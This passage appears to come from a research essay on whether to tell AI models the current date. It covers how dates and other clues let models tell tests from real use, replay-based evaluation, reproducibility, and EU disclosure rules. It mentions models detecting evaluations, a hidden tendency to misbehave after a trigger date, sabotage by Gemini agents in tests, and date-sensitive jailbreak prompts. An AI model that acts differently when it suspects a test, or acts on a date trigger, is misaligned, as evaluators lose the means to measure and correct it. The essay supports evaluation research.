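The current date is even harder to hide. An agent working on somebody's computer can see when files last changed and which versions of programs are installed. A version newer than any it has learned about shows that time has passed since its training data ended. Search results and emails usually carry exact dates. Removing only the year doesn't help much. A calendar entry for Thursday 3 September is almost certainly for 2026, because that date falls on a Thursday in no other year from 2021 to 2036.

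If a developer withholds the date only in tests, its absence can be a sign of a test. Withholding it everywhere avoids this problem but leaves every user with a model that hasn't been told the date.

Tests also contain many clues besides dates. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) notes that the models studied by Needham and colleagues could still tell tests from real use after the researchers removed explicit markers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a detector labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from every category of traditional test, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Removing the date from tests this easy to recognise would probably change little.

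The strongest reply is that a rough estimate is harder to act on than an exact date. Suppose a developer runs a test on 10 September 2026, but the test is dated 10 March 2026. A model that knows the current date can tell that the test's date is six months old. If GPT-5.4 had to estimate the current date from its release and a likely year of service, it could only place it between March 2026 and March 2027, so the test's date would look normal. A model that could only estimate the date would also have trouble acting on a hidden tendency to misbehave after a certain day, because it couldn't easily tell whether that day had come.

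This reply is reasonable for a chat with no files or web access. It is much less convincing for agents, which often find an exact date in the first files they open and can do more damage than a chat assistant. A test from 2024 would also look wrong even to a model with only a rough idea of the date. A developer can get the same protection by updating the test, which removes the six-month gap a model might notice.

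Withholding the date could also lead more models to treat real news as fiction, as Gemini did, because they would have to rely on an outdated estimate of the year.

Whether the safety benefit of withholding dates outweighs the loss to users depends on the product. A translation service would lose almost nothing, but an assistant that books appointments can't work without the date. For a general assistant, the loss is certain and recurs every day, while the safety gain is unmeasured and shrinks with each additional clue in the test. Withholding is therefore a poor default. It could make sense for a model with a narrow job, such as reviewing short pieces of code inside a company, if the files it reads contain no dates.

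### How much a model should know about its situation

The wider debate covers everything a model knows about itself, and few contributors discuss dates in particular. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes excluding any documents that could teach a model about its own internal workings or about how people detect and neutralise misaligned AI. The crude version would exclude machine learning papers and forums such as LessWrong. The essay suggests that this might make models much safer with almost no loss of general capability.

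That reasoning doesn't apply well to dates. Many users need an assistant to know what day it is, while few need it to know how its developer monitors it. Filtering documents also removes information that a model would struggle to reconstruct, but a model that isn't told the date can often find it in the next file it reads.

The LessWrong post *situational awareness is mostly here to stay* argues that developers probably can't limit a model's situational awareness much in practice. They could leave out context, supply false information or alter the model's internal activity, but a model that knows more about its surroundings also does its job better. The post therefore predicts that developers will keep supplying as much context as possible. It makes an exception for evaluations, where awareness may defeat the purpose, and for blind reviews. That exception doesn't suit dates, because if developers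 left them out only during tests, their absence would be a clue that the model was being tested.

Anthropic favours telling models more about their situation. It describes *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants Claude to think and behave, as a sincere attempt to help Claude understand its situation and the company's motives. Anthropic hopes that Claude will usually understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rules the company might write. The same reasoning supports telling a model its training cutoff and the current date, because a model that understands why its knowledge is out of date can handle a question about recent news without a separate rule for each case.

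In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden takes a position in between. He wants people to be able to make credible offers to AI systems whose goals differ from their own, such as paying a model for revealing that it is misaligned. A model that has been through many invented scenarios might not believe such an offer. Finnveden still accepts some deception, including test scenarios and false information that makes safety measures harder to subvert. He thinks developers could keep most of the benefit of this deception while telling models that some of what they have seen on these subjects is false, without saying which parts.

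A developer could do the same with dates by telling a model that customers and testers sometimes set the date in its prompt, which would warn it about invented dates. The warning would have to be mild, because a model that learned to distrust dates might dismiss real ones, as Gemini did.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns Finnveden's proposal into a sample company policy. The company would put certain statements inside special tags and promise not to lie there, with narrow exceptions. It would use the tags rarely, and a model shouldn't assume that untagged statements are deceptive. Testers could still put an invented date outside the tags. Withholding a date is milder than inventing one, since the model hasn't been told anything false.

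### Making the dates in tests match

The simplest form of matching is to update a test's dates before each run. The dates in emails and log files have to change along with the current date, or a prompt dated September would include files from March. Software can move all the dates forward by the same amount, and the weekdays stay right if that amount is a whole number of weeks. For example, a scenario set on Tuesday 3 March 2026 could move 26 weeks to Tuesday 1 September. But an email asking for a report "before Easter" would then arrive in September, so somebody still has to check the text.

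Developers can also test a model with the real product's system prompt and software. Ahlqvist and colleagues do this with a method called DISH, which runs the model inside the actual deployment software instead of an imitation. If that software adds the date, the date will also appear in the test, in the same place and format. The simulated user and any invented files still need dates that match.

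Matching dates can't make every test convincing. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. Dates are part of the environment, so correcting them doesn't make a task look less like a trap. The effects of task and environment are also easy to confuse in results. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, Lindner and colleagues reduced measured sabotage by Gemini agents to near zero by making the environments more realistic and giving the agents fewer nudges to misbehave. Because they made both changes together, the drop can't be attributed to realism alone.

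Replaying real conversations goes further, because the tasks are real too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers took the openings of real conversations, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.2 write new replies, which they compared with its original conversations. Three measures of evaluation awareness came within 2.6 times their level in real use, so the detector classified at most about 14% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with nearly all the traditional ones. Another method, LURE, replays a real agent session and adds a test request at the end.

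Old conversations contain old dates, however, and a new model usually has a later cutoff than the model that took part in them. Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026. If Anthropic tested it on conversations from April 2026, any date in the system prompts would be earlier than the model's cutoff, which is impossible in real use. Updating the date would fix that, but the new date could conflict with a user's mention of that morning's news. Replaying only conversations from after the new model's cutoff is safer, though a developer may have just a few months of them before release.

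### When a test needs a fixed date

A test that uses today's date is realistic but not repeatable, because the date changes from day to day. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a programmer who needed a fixed date to match old search results, and the date that OpenAI added spoiled the comparison.

The case for hiding the real date is even stronger in tests of forecasting. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so telling a model that its answer is being graded in 2025 would let it rule out "yes" without forecasting anything. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers in a similar way.

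Later information can still get into such a test even with a fixed date. When Paleka and colleagues limited a web search to pages from January through September 2024, it returned a page supposedly published on 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Saved search results that somebody has checked are safer than a live search with a date filter.

Results are harder to reproduce if the date given to the model changes, even on tests that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues gave models the same questions with nine different dates from 2024 to 2026. Between two of these dates, a typical model switched between right and wrong on 6.6% of the questions. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Most of the changes cancelled out, so overall scores typically moved by only 2.3 percentage points. A researcher who compares total scores may hardly notice, but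 one who studies which questions a model gets wrong could reach different conclusions from one day to the next.

The same happens with a commercial model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, to which OpenAI supplied the date, on each day of one week in December 2025. Its scores on a set of difficult science questions varied by up to 4%. Repeating each test on the same day gave identical scores, which suggests that the date caused the variation.

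Few researchers control for the date. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used testing frameworks, and none fixed the date by default. They also found 16 published papers that used models whose prompts include the current date. None of these papers reported the date, although 13 named the hardware.

Safety results can depend on the date too. Zahran and colleagues collected 786 prompts that made Llama 3.2 3B comply with harmful requests on one date, then retried them on eight other dates from 2024 to 2026. On each of these dates, between 15% and 32% of the prompts no longer worked. Over half failed on at least one date, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. The researchers had selected prompts that worked on the first date, so some were bound to be borderline. On a separate set of harmless prompts, no date in this period significantly changed how often any model refused.

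Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the prompt where possible, and otherwise fixing and reporting it. Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing, recording and reporting it. Removing the date is reasonable when comparing models on algebra, but a safety test should keep it if the real product includes one. Using a single fixed date is also risky for a safety test, as the 786 prompts show. Developers could instead run the test with several recent dates in the prompt and report the range of results, and use one fixed date to compare versions.

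All this requires control over the date the model is given. The template for Meta's Llama models has a setting for it called "date_string", and the harmony library for gpt-oss has a similar field. A provider that adds dates to its hosted models could offer the same control, using the real date unless the customer sets another. The customer's date should replace the provider's everywhere, including in text that comes with a search tool, or the model will be given two conflicting dates.

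Such a setting would give customers little new power to mislead a model, since they can already write a false date in their own instructions. Testers would still have to choose a date after the model's cutoff for a realistic scenario. An impossible date doesn't always affect the answers, though. Zahran and colleagues also tried 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a badly set clock might produce, and found that these dates affected accuracy no more than ordinary dates did.

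### Telling the public

A developer that leaves the cutoff out of the prompt can still publish it. Users can then decide when to turn on web search, and forecasters can choose questions whose answers weren't in the model's training data. Publishing the cutoff has little effect on the model itself, because its pre-training data can't include a page the developer writes after that data is collected. A model with web search could still look the page up.

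In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The template is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), and it asks for several dates:

- the month and year in which the developer last collected or obtained training data
- whether the model goes on training on new data after that
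- the months in which the developer's own web crawling began and ended
- approximate start and end dates for large public datasets, if known
- the date on which the model went on the EU market

None of these is exactly a cutoff. The first records when the developer obtained the data, which may be long after the data were created. A company that bought a newspaper archive in August 2025 would have to enter August 2025 or later, even if the archive ended in 2020. The summary also covers post-training, so user feedback collected shortly before release could determine the date. Mondaq's *European Commission's AI Code of Practice and Training Data Summary Template* lists a "knowledge cutoff date" among the contents, but the adopted template has no field with that name.

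For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the field would have to show July 2025 or later, at least six months after the model's reliable cutoff. The EU date is therefore most useful for knowing what the model can't have seen. A user deciding how far to trust its answers still needs the developer's reliable cutoff, which the template doesn't require.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must publish the summary by the time a model goes on the EU market. If they train the model further on new data that changes the summary, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish it. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is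 higher. The template covers only what developers tell the public, so a company could complete every field without telling its model either date.
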